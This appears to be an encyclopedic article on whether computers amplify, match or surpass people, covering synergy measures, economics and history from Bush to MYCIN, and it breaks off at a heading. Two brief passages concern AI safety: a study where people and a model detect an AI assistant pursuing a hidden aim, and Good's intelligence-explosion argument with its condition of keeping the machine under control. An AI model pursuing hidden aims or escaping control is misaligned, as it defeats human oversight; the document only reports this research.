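# Human-computer complementarity: do computers amplify people, match them or surpass them?

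## What it means for a computer to complement a person

Human-computer complementarity is the idea that a person and a computer can do better work together than apart, because each is good at things the other does badly. Since the early days of electronic computers in the 1940s, some engineers and psychologists have held that computers add to human thinking without equalling it, while others have expected machines to equal human thinking and then surpass it. The two camps have often argued about different things. "The computer helps", "the computer wins" and "the computer is as intelligent as a person" are separate claims, but people regularly offer evidence for one as though it settled another.

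There are three separate questions. Does a person do better with the computer than without it? Does a person with the computer do better than the computer alone? And how general is the computer's ability, on a range from one task to nearly everything people do with their minds?

A pocket calculator does long multiplication faster and more reliably than any person, which makes it *narrowly superhuman*, meaning better than the best people at one bounded task. A shopkeeper multiplies better with a calculator than with a pencil. But the shopkeeper and the calculator together do not multiply better than the calculator alone, and probably do slightly worse, because people sometimes press the wrong key. The calculator can do only arithmetic, so it just helps its owner, even though it surpasses everyone at its task.

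The second answer depends on the task, so a claim that computers complement people means little without a specified task. If the shopkeeper wants to know whether to borrow money for a second shop, the calculator alone cannot begin. Someone has to decide which costs count, which sales figures to believe and whether last December was a fluke. This takes *judgement*, which is deciding what matters, which question to ask and when a rule does not apply, as distinct from calculating an answer. The shopkeeper and calculator together easily beat the calculator alone on the loan decision.

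### A hundred cases

*Amplification* means that a person with a computer does better than the same person alone. *Synergy* means that the two together do better than either alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) write both as inequalities in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, a review of 106 experiments with artificial intelligence (AI). Let H, AI and HAI be the scores of the person alone, the computer alone and the two together. Amplification, which they call human augmentation, is HAI > H. Synergy is HAI > max(H, AI), which is harder to achieve when the computer alone outscores the person alone. Many papers, including *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026), use "complementarity" to mean synergy.

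In an invented example, a doctor and a computer separately check the same 100 X-rays for broken bones.

| | Computer right | Computer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person right** | 58 | 12 | 70 |
| **Person wrong** | 22 | 8 | 30 |
| **Total** | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The doctor alone scores 70 and the computer alone 80. Both are right on 58 X-rays, only the doctor on 12, and only the computer on 22. If the pair always followed whichever was right, it would score 58 + 12 + 22 = 92. That figure is the *best-of-two ceiling*. Both misread the remaining 8 X-rays.

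Suppose a doctor scores 70 alone and a computer scores 80 alone. The doctor then sees the computer's answers and makes the final decision. If the pair scores 78, there is amplification, because the pair did better than the doctor alone, but no synergy, because it did worse than the computer alone. If the pair scores 82, there is both amplification and synergy.

A handful of decisions accounts for the gap between those two results. An *override* is a final decision that follows the person's answer instead of the computer's. If the doctor leaves alone the X-rays on which the two agree, the score starts at the computer's 80. Each override then adds a point if it is among the 12 cases where only the doctor was right, and subtracts one if it is among the 22 where only the computer was right. A doctor with 4 good overrides and 6 bad ones scores 78, while one with 7 good and 5 bad scores 82. The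 experiments of 2019–2026 address why some people override well and others badly.

Both amplification and synergy occur in real data. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) that used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI with the same accuracy, 73%, on different tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI. This is amplification, since the AI helped them but they still scored four points less than the AI scored alone. When identifying birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, which is synergy.

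The ceiling depends on how much the doctor's and computer's mistakes overlap, which can't be worked out from their accuracy scores alone. If the doctor scores 70 and the computer 80, the ceiling could be as low as 80, if the doctor also missed every X-ray the computer missed, or as high as 100, if they never missed the same one. Measuring the overlap requires a case-by-case table. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) extends this table by adding whether the final decision was right, which gives eight patterns. In one of them, the doctor was right at first but then followed wrong advice from the computer.

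Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, filled in such a table with 952 test questions on science, reading, facts and the detection of deception. The computer was OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, a small language model (software that generates text). The people were members of the public recruited online, and their majority answer counted as the human answer. Both were right on 390 questions, only the model on 266, only the people on 85 and neither on 211. The people therefore scored 49.9% and the model 68.9%, and the ceiling was 77.8%. The researchers then wrote a rule that picked the human or the machine answer according to how confident each side was, and it scored 69.3%. Of the 85 questions that only the people had right, the rule chose the human answer on 9. Its gain of 0.4 points over the model is far too small to distinguish from chance in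 a study of this size, as the researchers acknowledge.

The ceiling applies only when the pair chooses between two finished answers. Ferrario and colleagues point out that people who exchange information with a computer may arrive at an answer that neither had proposed. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) derives mathematical bounds on what pairs can achieve, but it also excludes discussion that produces new answers. In a small example from Xu and colleagues, the model alone and the people alone each scored zero on a handful of very hard academic questions, so the ceiling was zero. When the model split the questions into smaller ones and people answered the parts about which it was unsure, the combination got two right.

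Synergy is also a relative measure, and Ferrario and colleagues think researchers have relied on it too much. A pair that scores 30 when its members score 20 and 25 alone has synergy but is still useless. The definition also leaves out time and effort. Reading two more X-rays in a hundred correctly might justify a minute's thought on each, but hardly half an hour.

Most experiments cannot detect synergy, because they never test the computer alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, gathered 1,955 comparisons of people using generative AI with people working without it. Only 171 included a score for the AI alone. Across the full set, people with AI did better than people alone by about half a standard deviation (0.53). In the 171, people with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. AI agents searched for the papers, read them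 and extracted the data, and the authors checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the exact figures deserve some caution, but the scarcity of AI-alone tests is harder to doubt.

Sometimes a meaningful test of the computer alone is impossible. If the aim is for a person to learn chess, for example, the computer's own score is irrelevant. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a survey of chess research, concludes that such studies can establish only that the computer amplifies the person.

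### Complements and substitutes in economics

Economists use the word "complement" differently. When an *economic complement* to a person's work becomes cheaper or better, the value of that work rises, whereas the same change in an *economic substitute* lowers demand for the work. Neither definition depends on how well the person performs.

The usual measure of complementarity is the elasticity of substitution, or how easily a firm can swap machine effort for human effort. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) gives the example of a firm that uses 10 units each of machine and human effort to produce 10 units of output. An upgrade then doubles the machine's effectiveness. With a low elasticity of 0.5, output rises to 13.3, because the unchanged human effort limits it. With a high elasticity of 5, the same formula gives about 14.8. The upgrade makes human effort much more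 valuable when the machine cannot easily replace it. The output added by one extra unit of human effort rises by 78% in the low-elasticity case and by 8% in the high-elasticity case.

In that formula, the value of extra human effort never falls, but it can fall once the economy has other inputs, such as buildings and ordinary machinery. In the model of *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), more AI raises wages and the demand for labour if the elasticity is below about 3, and lowers both if it is above that.

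A computer can complement people in the performance sense without complementing them in the economic sense. Suppose ten clerks in an office each process 100 insurance claims a day, and a new program lets each of them process 125. Every clerk performs better with the program. If the office still receives 1,000 claims a day, it now needs only eight clerks. If cheaper processing attracts business and claims rise to 1,500, it needs twelve. The program helps each clerk equally in both cases, but the demand for clerks depends on the number of claims. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) summarises two opposing forces named by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo: a displacement effect, as machines take over tasks, and a productivity effect, as higher output and new tasks create work.

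Rost and Stephany (2026), in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, apply this reasoning to people at the start of their careers. They note that AI may help junior staff most, and that firms may therefore need fewer of them. They surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms about how AI would affect hiring over the next two years. The managers expected it to reduce hiring of beginners and, to a lesser extent, of experienced staff. Rost and Stephany had predicted that hiring of experienced staff would rise. These are expectations, and studies of actual junior employment disagree.

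It also matters whose work gains in value. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, imagine two tools for aircraft maintenance. One guides an untrained person through each repair. The other suggests tests and procedures to a trained mechanic, who still has to understand the aircraft. An experiment would probably find amplification with both. But the first tool makes the mechanic's training unnecessary, while the second makes it more valuable, as a stethoscope does for a doctor's training. The three economists call the second kind "pro-worker". Their colleague Joshua Gans, in *wtf is pro worker ai*, complains that he still does not know what the term covers after reading the paper. The two tools can still be told apart without the term, by whether they raise or lower the price of a mechanic's skill.

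### Better than whom?

Hardly anyone does skilled work unaided. Accountants have spreadsheets, and doctors have reference books and colleagues. An experiment that takes these aids away measures the value of having tools at all, rather than the value of adding one more.

*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) avoids the problem in a test of stock management by giving its "human-only" participants the recommendations of conventional planning software. In the AI-only condition, a language model received the same recommendations, and in the team condition, a person decided with help from both the software and the model. The team scored about 10% higher than the better of the other two conditions. This is synergy over a person with ordinary tools, which is the comparison a warehouse manager would want.

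A human-computer pair that outperforms its own members may still do worse than an expert. In the X-ray example, the pair scores 82. If a specialist scores 90 alone, a hospital would do better to send the X-rays to the specialist, provided the specialist has time for them. Xu and colleagues' participants were not specialists, and the researchers warn that experts might have produced very different results, especially on the graduate-level science questions.

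The number of people can also change whether humans or the model do better. In one part of the same study, people and a model judged whether an AI assistant in a conversation was pursuing a hidden aim. Individuals were right 77.8% of the time and the model 81.7%. The majority vote of several people was right 83.3% of the time, beating the model by only one conversation in 60.

An organisation compares whole arrangements of work. Rost and Stephany describe how an experienced employee who used to supervise juniors might supervise AI tools instead. A study of that employee with and without AI would find amplification but miss the replacement of the juniors, because they appear in neither condition. The firm is choosing between a senior with juniors and a senior with software, and that choice depends on wages, errors and the supply of future seniors.

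### Human-level and superhuman intelligence

Separate terms describe a computer whose ability is general. *Human-level intelligence*, or peer-level intelligence, is performance that matches skilled people across nearly all cognitive tasks. *Superhuman intelligence* is performance beyond the best people across nearly all cognitive tasks. A system that outdid every expert at half of all cognitive tasks and failed at the rest would have neither, even if its average performance were high.

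Other definitions, usually of artificial general intelligence (AGI), differ from one another. Acemoglu and colleagues quote OpenAI's definition, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition requires systems to be autonomous and to surpass people rather than match them, but only at most work, and only at work with economic value. A system that equaled skilled people at every cognitive task could still fail to meet this definition if it surpassed them at too few. Two pages later, Acemoglu and colleagues describe AGI as machines that exceed all human capabilities, which is a much more demanding standard. People who disagree about whether AGI is close may therefore be using different definitions.

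Human-level intelligence would not by itself rule out synergy. A computer as capable as a skilled person would probably still make different mistakes from that person, and when each is right on some questions the other gets wrong, the two together could score higher than either alone. In the study by Xu and colleagues, GPT-5-mini scored 19 points higher than the participants, but they were still right on 85 questions that it got wrong. Superhuman intelligence would leave far fewer such cases, and they would be harder to find, since a person who disagreed with the computer would nearly always be wrong.

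## Machines to extend thinking or to equal it, 1945–1968

When electronic computers were new, nobody could test whether people thought better with a computer. The engineers, psychologists and mathematicians who took up the question between 1945 and 1968 reasoned from wartime calculating machines, their experience of their own work and, later, a few programs that proved simple theorems or played chess badly.

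### Thinking as selection

Vannevar Bush, who had coordinated about 6,000 American scientists during the Second World War, complained in *As We May Think* (1945) that researchers were publishing far more than anyone could find again. His example was the laws of heredity, which biologists overlooked for a generation because Gregor Mendel's paper did not reach the few people able to build on it.

Bush's remedy was an imaginary desk called the memex. It would store its owner's books, letters and notes on microfilm and project them onto screens. Someone who added 5,000 pages a day would need hundreds of years to fill it. Libraries file an item in one place, but people remember by association, so the owner of a memex could link any two pages with a keystroke and build a named trail. In Bush's example, a reader wants to know why the short Turkish bow beat the English longbow in the Crusades. He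 links an encyclopedia article to a history, branches off into textbooks on elasticity and adds a page of his own. Years later he calls up the whole trail and copies it for a friend.

The memex does no reasoning. Bush expected it to beat human memory for permanence and clarity, but not for speed or flexibility, and he wrote that "for mature thought there is no mechanical substitute". But he counted little as mature thought. He argued that once a person has chosen the data and the method, the rest is repetition that a machine can do, whether adding a column of figures or drawing conclusions from premises. The mathematician would still judge, by intuition, which process to use.

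Bush saw selecting the right record as the bottleneck. In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1956) went further and argued that intelligence is basically selection. A note in his journals, indexed at ashby.info, describes solving a problem as finding an element in a set. A chess player selects from the legal moves, and a mathematician selects a proof from all possible strings of symbols. If so, a device that turns a small amount of selection into a large amount amplifies intelligence. Ashby compared such a device to a steam engine, whose operator uses little effort to direct far more power than any labourer has.

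Ashby's amplifier has two parts, as the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff explains. One generates possible answers, and the other tests them against a criterion a person has set. The two run in a loop until an answer passes. The person has to supply the criterion and build the machine, but does not need to know the range of possible answers. The generator can even be random, since, as TIME's *Intelligence Amplifier* quotes Ashby, any random sequence "if long enough, will contain all the answers".

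Random search can take too long. If a design consists of 100 yes-or-no choices, there are 2^100 possible designs, and a machine that tried a million a second would need about 40,000 trillion years to try them all. But if the design splits into ten independent parts with ten choices each, and the machine can test each part separately, it needs at most 10 × 1,024 = 10,240 trials, which take about a hundredth of a second. Random search is therefore useful only if the criterion lets the machine detect partial success. The criterion must also be much easier to state than the answer. Ashby noted in his journal that briefing a deputy takes as much capacity as doing the job oneself, and a person who had to specify every detail of the answer would gain nothing from the amplifier.

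Ashby's device belongs to both schools. A person decides what counts as success, as with any tool, but the machine may find answers that no person could.

### Licklider's working day

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) made a rough attempt to measure how much of a thinker's work a machine could take over, which Bush and Ashby had not done. In the spring and summer of 1957 he recorded what he did during the hours he regarded as work. About 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think: searching for information, calculating, plotting graphs, or teaching an assistant to plot them. To compare six experiments on how well people understand speech through noise, he spent several hours converting the figures because no two experiments had measured the noise in the same way. He then saw what he needed to know in a few seconds. He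 also found, to his embarrassment, that he often chose problems according to whether the clerical work was manageable.

Licklider was both the observer and the only subject of the study, which did not involve a computer. He acknowledged that the sample was inadequate and hoped that his days were not typical. Even if the 85% figure is accurate, a machine that did all the preparation instantly would let him finish the same work at most 6.7 times as fast, because the other 15% would take as long as before. If it removed half the preparation, he would be 1.7 times as fast. Neither estimate includes the value of problems he would otherwise have avoided.

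Licklider proposed a division of labour in which people would set the goals, form hypotheses, choose the criteria, judge the results and handle the rare situations for which the program had no routine. Computers would turn the hypotheses into models, test them against data, run simulations and plot the results. They would also attempt diagnosis and pattern recognition, but with "a clearly secondary status". All this had to happen at the speed of conversation, because a battle would be over before a commander could take a problem to a programmer the next day and receive 20 feet of printed numbers the following week.

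Licklider's main claim was one of amplification, that the partnership would do intellectual work much more effectively than a person alone. He also expected people and computers together to make the main intellectual advances for some time, which implies synergy, but he conceded "dominance in the distant future of cerebration to machines alone". A program by Herbert Gelernter already proved geometry theorems at about the pace of Brooklyn high-school students, with similar mistakes. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking by themselves before 1980. Licklider calculated that this left five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". He expected people to set the goals, but qualified this too with "at least in the early years".

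In *Licklider 1960* (2023), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy also reads Licklider as describing a stage that might pass but would last long enough to be worth planning for. Licklider accepted the rival school's forecast and disagreed mainly about what to do in the meantime.

### Fitts's list and Jordan's reply

Licklider's division of labour resembles a list that engineers already used. In a 1951 report on air traffic control, the American psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues compared people with the machines of the day. They thought people were better at six things: detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing large amounts of information for long periods and recalling the relevant part, reasoning inductively, and exercising judgement. Machines were better at five: responding quickly with smooth and precise force, doing repetitive work, storing information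 briefly and then erasing it, reasoning deductively (including calculation), and doing many things at once.

The list compares people with the machines of 1951. Machines improve much faster than people do, so entries tend to move from the human column to the machine column. If designers keep reassigning each job to whichever side does it better, people are left with whatever engineers have not yet automated. Licklider had seen this happen in large military control systems. He wrote that the people who remained were there "more to help than to be helped".

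Nehemiah Jordan, another American psychologist, objected in 1963 to comparing people with machines at all. To make the comparison, an engineer has to describe the person's work in terms that also fit a machine, such as speed, force or error rate. But once engineers can describe a job that precisely, they can usually build a machine that does it better, so the comparison favours the machine from the start. Jordan concluded that people and machines are complementary rather than comparable, because people are flexible but inconsistent, while machines are consistent but inflexible. He thought designers should ask how the two can do a job together instead of which should do it.

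Jordan was right about jobs that nobody has fully specified, such as the shopkeeper's decision about a loan. He went too far in treating "comparable" and "complementary" as opposites. The doctor and the computer reading X-rays are both comparable and complementary, since they answer the same questions but make different mistakes. Like Fitts's list, his claim that machines are inflexible described the machines of its time.

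### Engelbart's brick

Douglas Engelbart (1962), in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, also treated the person and the machine as one system. Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, wanted to increase people's ability to approach a complex problem, understand it and solve it. He identified four means of doing so:

- *artefacts*, the physical tools, including computers
- *language*, the concepts and symbols with which a person thinks
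- *methods*, the procedures and strategies for organising the work
- *training*, the practice that makes the other three usable

Engelbart gave the name "H-LAM/T system" to a human using language, artefacts and methodology in which he is trained. He first rejected Ashby's term "intelligence amplifier", then adopted it. He explained that the amplified intelligence belonged to the whole system and that nobody's native intelligence would rise.

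The four depend on one another, so a small change to a tool can lead to changes in the other three. Engelbart imagined a typewriter with a stylus that copies any printed passage the writer sweeps it across. At first this only saves retyping. But a writer who can rearrange drafts easily can adopt a new method, starting with thoughts in any order, keeping more elaborate notes and following more complicated lines of argument. If Engelbart was right, an experiment that gives people a new tool for an afternoon may miss much of its effect, because they will still be working the old way.

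Engelbart explored how tools affect thought by making one worse, which he found simpler than improving one. He tied a pencil to a brick, wrote a passage with it, and compared the results with typing and ordinary handwriting. Writing with the brick was slower and less precise. To hurry, the writer had to make larger letters, and writing the passage twice tired an untrained arm. Engelbart asked how civilisation would have developed if people had never had a better writing tool. He thought they would have kept records differently, and so organised commerce and government differently. He also expected that the effort of writing would have discouraged calculation and long written arguments.

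The test shows that a bad tool hinders writing, but not that a tool much better than a pencil would help as much as the brick hurts. Something else, such as the speed at which people form ideas, might limit them instead. The consequences for civilisation were speculation. Engelbart called his framework rudimentary and said that improving the system would take experiments.

To speed up the research, he proposed that researchers pursue the quickest gains first and then use their increased effectiveness to pursue the next ones. He recommended starting with a system to help computer programmers, who could presumably then build better tools, including tools for programming.

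### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The British statistician I. J. Good proposed a similar loop in which machines make the improvements. The mathematician Alan Turing had already warned in 1951 that a machine that could think might think better than people do. Even if people could switch it off, he said, they should "feel greatly humbled", as Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, recalls. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, turned that possibility into an argument, which the philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, treats as the basic case for an intelligence explosion:

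1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. This would lead to an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make.

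Good made the last step conditional on the machine being "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", as quoted in an article from Santa Clara University.

The third step follows from the first two. The fourth also assumes that improvements do not shrink too quickly from one generation of machines to the next. Suppose the first machine has an ability of 100 on some scale. If each generation is 10% better than the last, ability doubles about every seven generations and keeps growing. But if the first improvement adds 10 points and each later one adds half as much as the one before, ability never passes 120. We cannot determine from Good's definition which case is closer to the truth or how long each generation takes. Evidence on machines improving machines came only decades later.

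The argument also assumes that people can build the first such machine. Good (1962) had argued in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* that they could. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. For many times the cost, engineers could then probably build one with the latent intelligence of a human baby, and for a little more, a baby Newton. They would educate it, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and more economical machine. Good assumed, but did not show, that most of the difference between a lizard and Newton is a matter of expense.

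Good thought it possible but unlikely that machines would reach a ceiling. They would then be "merely fantastically useful" for finding information. They would also translate languages and write music and poetry at great speed, but most of it would seem uninspired by the standards of gifted people.

### Simon's two forecasts

The American social scientist Herbert Simon expected machines to match people at least as soon as Good did. In a 1957 talk, published the next year, he and his colleague Allen Newell forecast that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. In *The New Science of Management Decision* (1960), Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be technically capable of doing any work a person can do. He repeated the forecast in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965).

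People often quote that sentence alone, but Simon went on to separate what machines could do from what employers would pay them to do. He expected machines to equal people in performance, but people to stay employed through comparative advantage, the principle that each party gains by specialising where its relative advantage is greatest, even if the other is better at everything. He thought people would keep doing some manual work in rough surroundings, operating machines such as earth-movers, solving some unstructured problems, and providing face-to-face services.

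### What became of the forecasts

| Forecast | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Licklider: a machine that recognises about 2,000 spoken words | about 1965 | Missed; a leading system of 1976 recognised about 1,000 |
| Newell and Simon: a computer as world chess champion | 1967 | Missed; a computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997 |
| Good in 1962: machines that design better machines and transform science | 1978 | Missed |
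| Simon: machines able to do any human work | 1980 | Missed |
| Good in 1965: an ultraintelligent machine, more probably than not | 2000 | Missed |

Licklider's entry shows that believers in partnership could also be too optimistic. He reported that several organisations would gladly undertake to build the speech recogniser in five years. Bush, by contrast, underestimated hardware. He expected future calculating machines to be at least 100 times as fast as those of 1945, but the increase was far larger.

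The forecasts of general ability relied heavily on programs that solved puzzles. Geometry and chess have exact rules and a clear test of success, which suits Ashby's kind of search. Running a company or diagnosing an unusual illness often has neither. Licklider had hoped that the General Problem Solver, a program by Newell, Simon and J. C. Shaw, might remove some of the restrictions on earlier programs. The program solved well-defined puzzles but did not lead to general ability.

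Several of the assumptions behind these predictions have held up better than the dates. Good guessed that the first ultraintelligent machine would use vast artificial neural circuits, and the leading AI systems of 2026 are large neural networks, though that does not make them ultraintelligent. Licklider's observation that much intellectual work is preparation still explains why a machine can help an expert without sharing the expert's judgement. Fitts's list of things people do better than machines has held up poorly. Machines now store and retrieve far more than anyone can remember, and they outperform people at many kinds of pattern recognition. Judgement and improvisation are harder to measure, and whether people are still better at them is disputed.

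The supporters of partnership also built much of what they had described. From 1962 Licklider ran an office at the US Defense Department's research agency that funded computers many people could use at once and some of Engelbart's work. In December 1968 Engelbart demonstrated a working system in San Francisco, with a mouse, text he could edit and rearrange on a screen, and links between documents much like Bush's trails. A colleague some 30 miles away worked on the same document with him. The demonstration showed that such a system could work, but it did not compare the system's users with people working on paper, so it could not show how much the system improved their thinking.

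## Formulas against expert judgement, 1954–2022

Years before Engelbart's demonstration, psychologists had begun to test whether a trained person or a fixed formula, given the facts about a student, a prisoner or a patient, better predicts what happens next. A clerk could work out most of the early formulas by hand, but in doing so the clerk followed the same steps a computer would. These studies therefore gave the first substantial data on how people compare with machines at work that professionals regarded as expertise.

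### Meehl's comparison and the broken leg

Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, collected studies comparing clinical and statistical predictions in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). In clinical prediction, a person weighs the information in their head. In statistical prediction, a fixed rule combines it, so anyone who applies the rule gets the same answer. Meehl counted between 16 and 20 relevant studies, depending on how strict he was. In all but one, the statistical predictions were about as accurate as the clinical ones or more so, according to the extracts in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*.

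One of these studies, by Theodore Sarbin, compared two ways of predicting 162 students' first-term grades. A clerk put each student's school rank and aptitude score into an equation. Counsellors, most of whom had doctorates, saw both numbers, further tests, an eight-page form and notes from a preliminary interview, and then interviewed the student. For men, the correlation with actual grades was 0.45 for the equation's predictions and 0.35 for the counsellors'. A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. For women, the figures were 0.70 and 0.69. The differences could easily be due to chance, but the extra information gave the counsellors no visible advantage.

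Another study, of 14 counsellors and 543 students, tested how well counsellors predicted with a formula's help. Counsellors who predicted badly alone did as well as the good ones once they could consult the formula's table. But counsellors who knew the formula's prediction still tended to do worse than the formula alone, though the difference was only borderline statistically significant. The formula therefore amplified the weaker counsellors but produced no synergy, a pattern that recurs in the experiments of 2019–2026.

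The psychologist Gordon Allport objected to the whole approach. If 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, he argued, it does not follow that this particular delinquent has an 80% chance of doing so. Meehl replied that a parole board has to decide thousands of cases, and it will make more mistakes if it goes against the odds without good reason.

Meehl also described a good reason to overrule a formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but someone then learns that he has just broken his leg. The sensible choice is to abandon the formula. It leaves out broken legs because they are too rare to affect the data statisticians use to build such formulas, but a person can see at once that this one matters.

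The example is an unusually easy case, though it is often used to defend experts who overrule formulas. The leg is definitely broken, and a broken leg almost certainly keeps the professor at home. When a therapist senses that a patient is hiding something, the impression may be wrong, and even if it is right, its effect on the outcome is uncertain. Sarbin's counsellors did not beat his equation, which suggests that they could not reliably spot facts as decisive as a broken leg in an interview.

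Meehl thought the early studies too few and too similar to support a sweeping conclusion. Most were about predicting success in training, reoffending or recovery from serious mental illness. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), Grove, Zald and colleagues gathered 136 studies of human health and behaviour that compared formulas with expert judgement, and converted the results to a common scale. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, they did substantially better in 33–47% of the studies, and people did substantially better in 6–16%. The rest were close to ties. The type of judge and the amount of experience made little difference, and people did relatively worse when the information included a clinical interview. In most of the few studies where people did substantially better, they had information that the formula lacked, as in the broken-leg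 case.

A 10% advantage is modest, and a tie is the most common result, or close to it. But when the two tie, the formula is still the better choice if it takes almost no time to use and the expert needs an hour.

### Why a model of an expert can beat the expert

Building a statistical formula normally requires records of how past cases turned out, which are often unavailable. Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, tested modelling the expert's judgements instead. Meehl had asked 29 clinical psychologists to rate how likely each of 861 psychiatric patients was to be psychotic rather than neurotic, based on 11 scores from a personality questionnaire. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted the weighted sum of the 11 scores that best matched that psychologist's ratings, without using the true diagnoses. Even so, the typical model's ratings had a correlation of 0.31 with the diagnoses,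 compared with 0.28 for the typical psychologist's.

People are inconsistent. A psychologist who is tired or distracted may rate the same profile differently on Monday and Friday, and this random variation can only reduce accuracy. The model keeps the psychologist's usual weights and removes the variation. Goldberg expressed the comparison in two equations:

- psychologist's accuracy = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)
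- model's accuracy = G × Rₑ

Here Rₑ (0.46) is how well the best possible weighted sum predicts the diagnosis, and G (0.68) is how closely the psychologist's weighted sum agrees with the best one. Rₛ (0.77) is how well a weighted sum predicts the psychologist's ratings, and C (0.08) measures any skill that a weighted sum doesn't capture, such as noticing that two scores mean more in combination than separately.

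The model's accuracy is 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31. The psychologist keeps only 77% of this, about 0.24, because of inconsistency. The second term, which reflects what the psychologist sees and the model misses, adds about 0.05, less than the amount lost. The total of 0.29 differs slightly from the reported 0.28 because the inputs are rounded averages.

Averaging supports this explanation. When Goldberg averaged all 29 psychologists' ratings of each patient, much of the random variation cancelled out, and the average scored 0.35, against 0.33 for the model of that average. A hospital could therefore remove much of the noise and keep the insight by consulting 29 psychologists about every patient, but this would be impractical.

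Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, asked whether the models worked because they captured the experts' wisdom. He and Bernard Corrigan had replaced the experts' weights with random ones, 10,000 times for each data set, fixing only the direction of each factor, so that better school grades always counted in a student's favour. They also tried giving every factor equal weight. These are the average correlations with the real outcomes:

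| What was predicted | Judge | Model of the judge | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged by students there | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| The same grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Staff ratings of Oregon graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Random weights did about as well as the experts' own or better, so the experts' sense of how much each factor matters added little. But their knowledge of which factors matter, and in which direction, was essential. In a study by Hillel Einhorn that Dawes describes, doctors examined tissue from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded specific features and then rated the overall severity. Their ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the features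 they had recorded did predict survival. Dawes concluded that people are good at choosing and coding information but bad at combining it. His evidence supports a division of labour much like Licklider's.

The bottom row of the table is weaker evidence than it looks. The staff rated only students whom the admissions committee had accepted, and only 23 of the 111 could be matched to the committee's ratings. If the committee had correctly rejected hundreds of hopeless applicants, the correlation would not reflect that. The same problem is much more serious when judges decide whom to send to jail.

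### MYCIN

In the 1970s, Edward Shortliffe and colleagues at Stanford University developed MYCIN, a program that recommended antibiotics for serious infections. It was an expert system, which meant its developers had written specialists' knowledge into it as several hundred if-then rules. Under one rule, if a bacterium was rod-shaped and did not hold a certain stain, and the patient had a weakened immune system, this counted as partial evidence that the bacterium belonged to a particular species.

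An early evaluation of MYCIN was encouraging but hard to interpret. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* explains that the evaluators knew which advice came from the program, and that the specialists disagreed about the best treatment. In *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) therefore hid the source of each prescription. For each of ten meningitis cases, they collected ten prescriptions, one each from MYCIN, five specialists, three less senior people and the doctors who had treated the patient. Eight outside experts judged every prescription, producing 800 assessments.

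The experts found 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable. The five specialists scored between 42.5% and 62.5%, and a medical student scored 30%. Each prescriber received 80 assessments, so MYCIN beat the best specialist by 52 acceptable ratings to 50. This is good evidence that a program could match specialists on a narrow task, but no evidence that it could surpass them. The experts judged only whether they approved of the treatment. Nobody gave doctors MYCIN's advice to see whether they improved, so the study could not detect amplification or synergy.

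No hospital adopted MYCIN for routine care, for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. It was not connected to patients' records, so a doctor had to type in answers to its questions, which could take half an hour. It ran on a large research computer and covered only a few kinds of infection. Nobody had settled who would be responsible if its advice harmed a patient.

Even a formula that takes seconds to use can meet resistance. Goldberg found a simple sum of five questionnaire scores that outperformed each of the 29 psychologists on the full set of patients. Dawes reports that a veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor tried it, then dropped it because it made obvious errors. People notice a formula's absurd mistakes but often have no similar record of their own mistakes.

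MYCIN had more influence on programmers than on doctors. Wyatt, a researcher in medical computing, credits its developers with starting the wave of expert systems in the early 1980s by publishing their methods and sharing EMYCIN, a version that others could fill with rules for other subjects.

### Weizenbaum and Dreyfus

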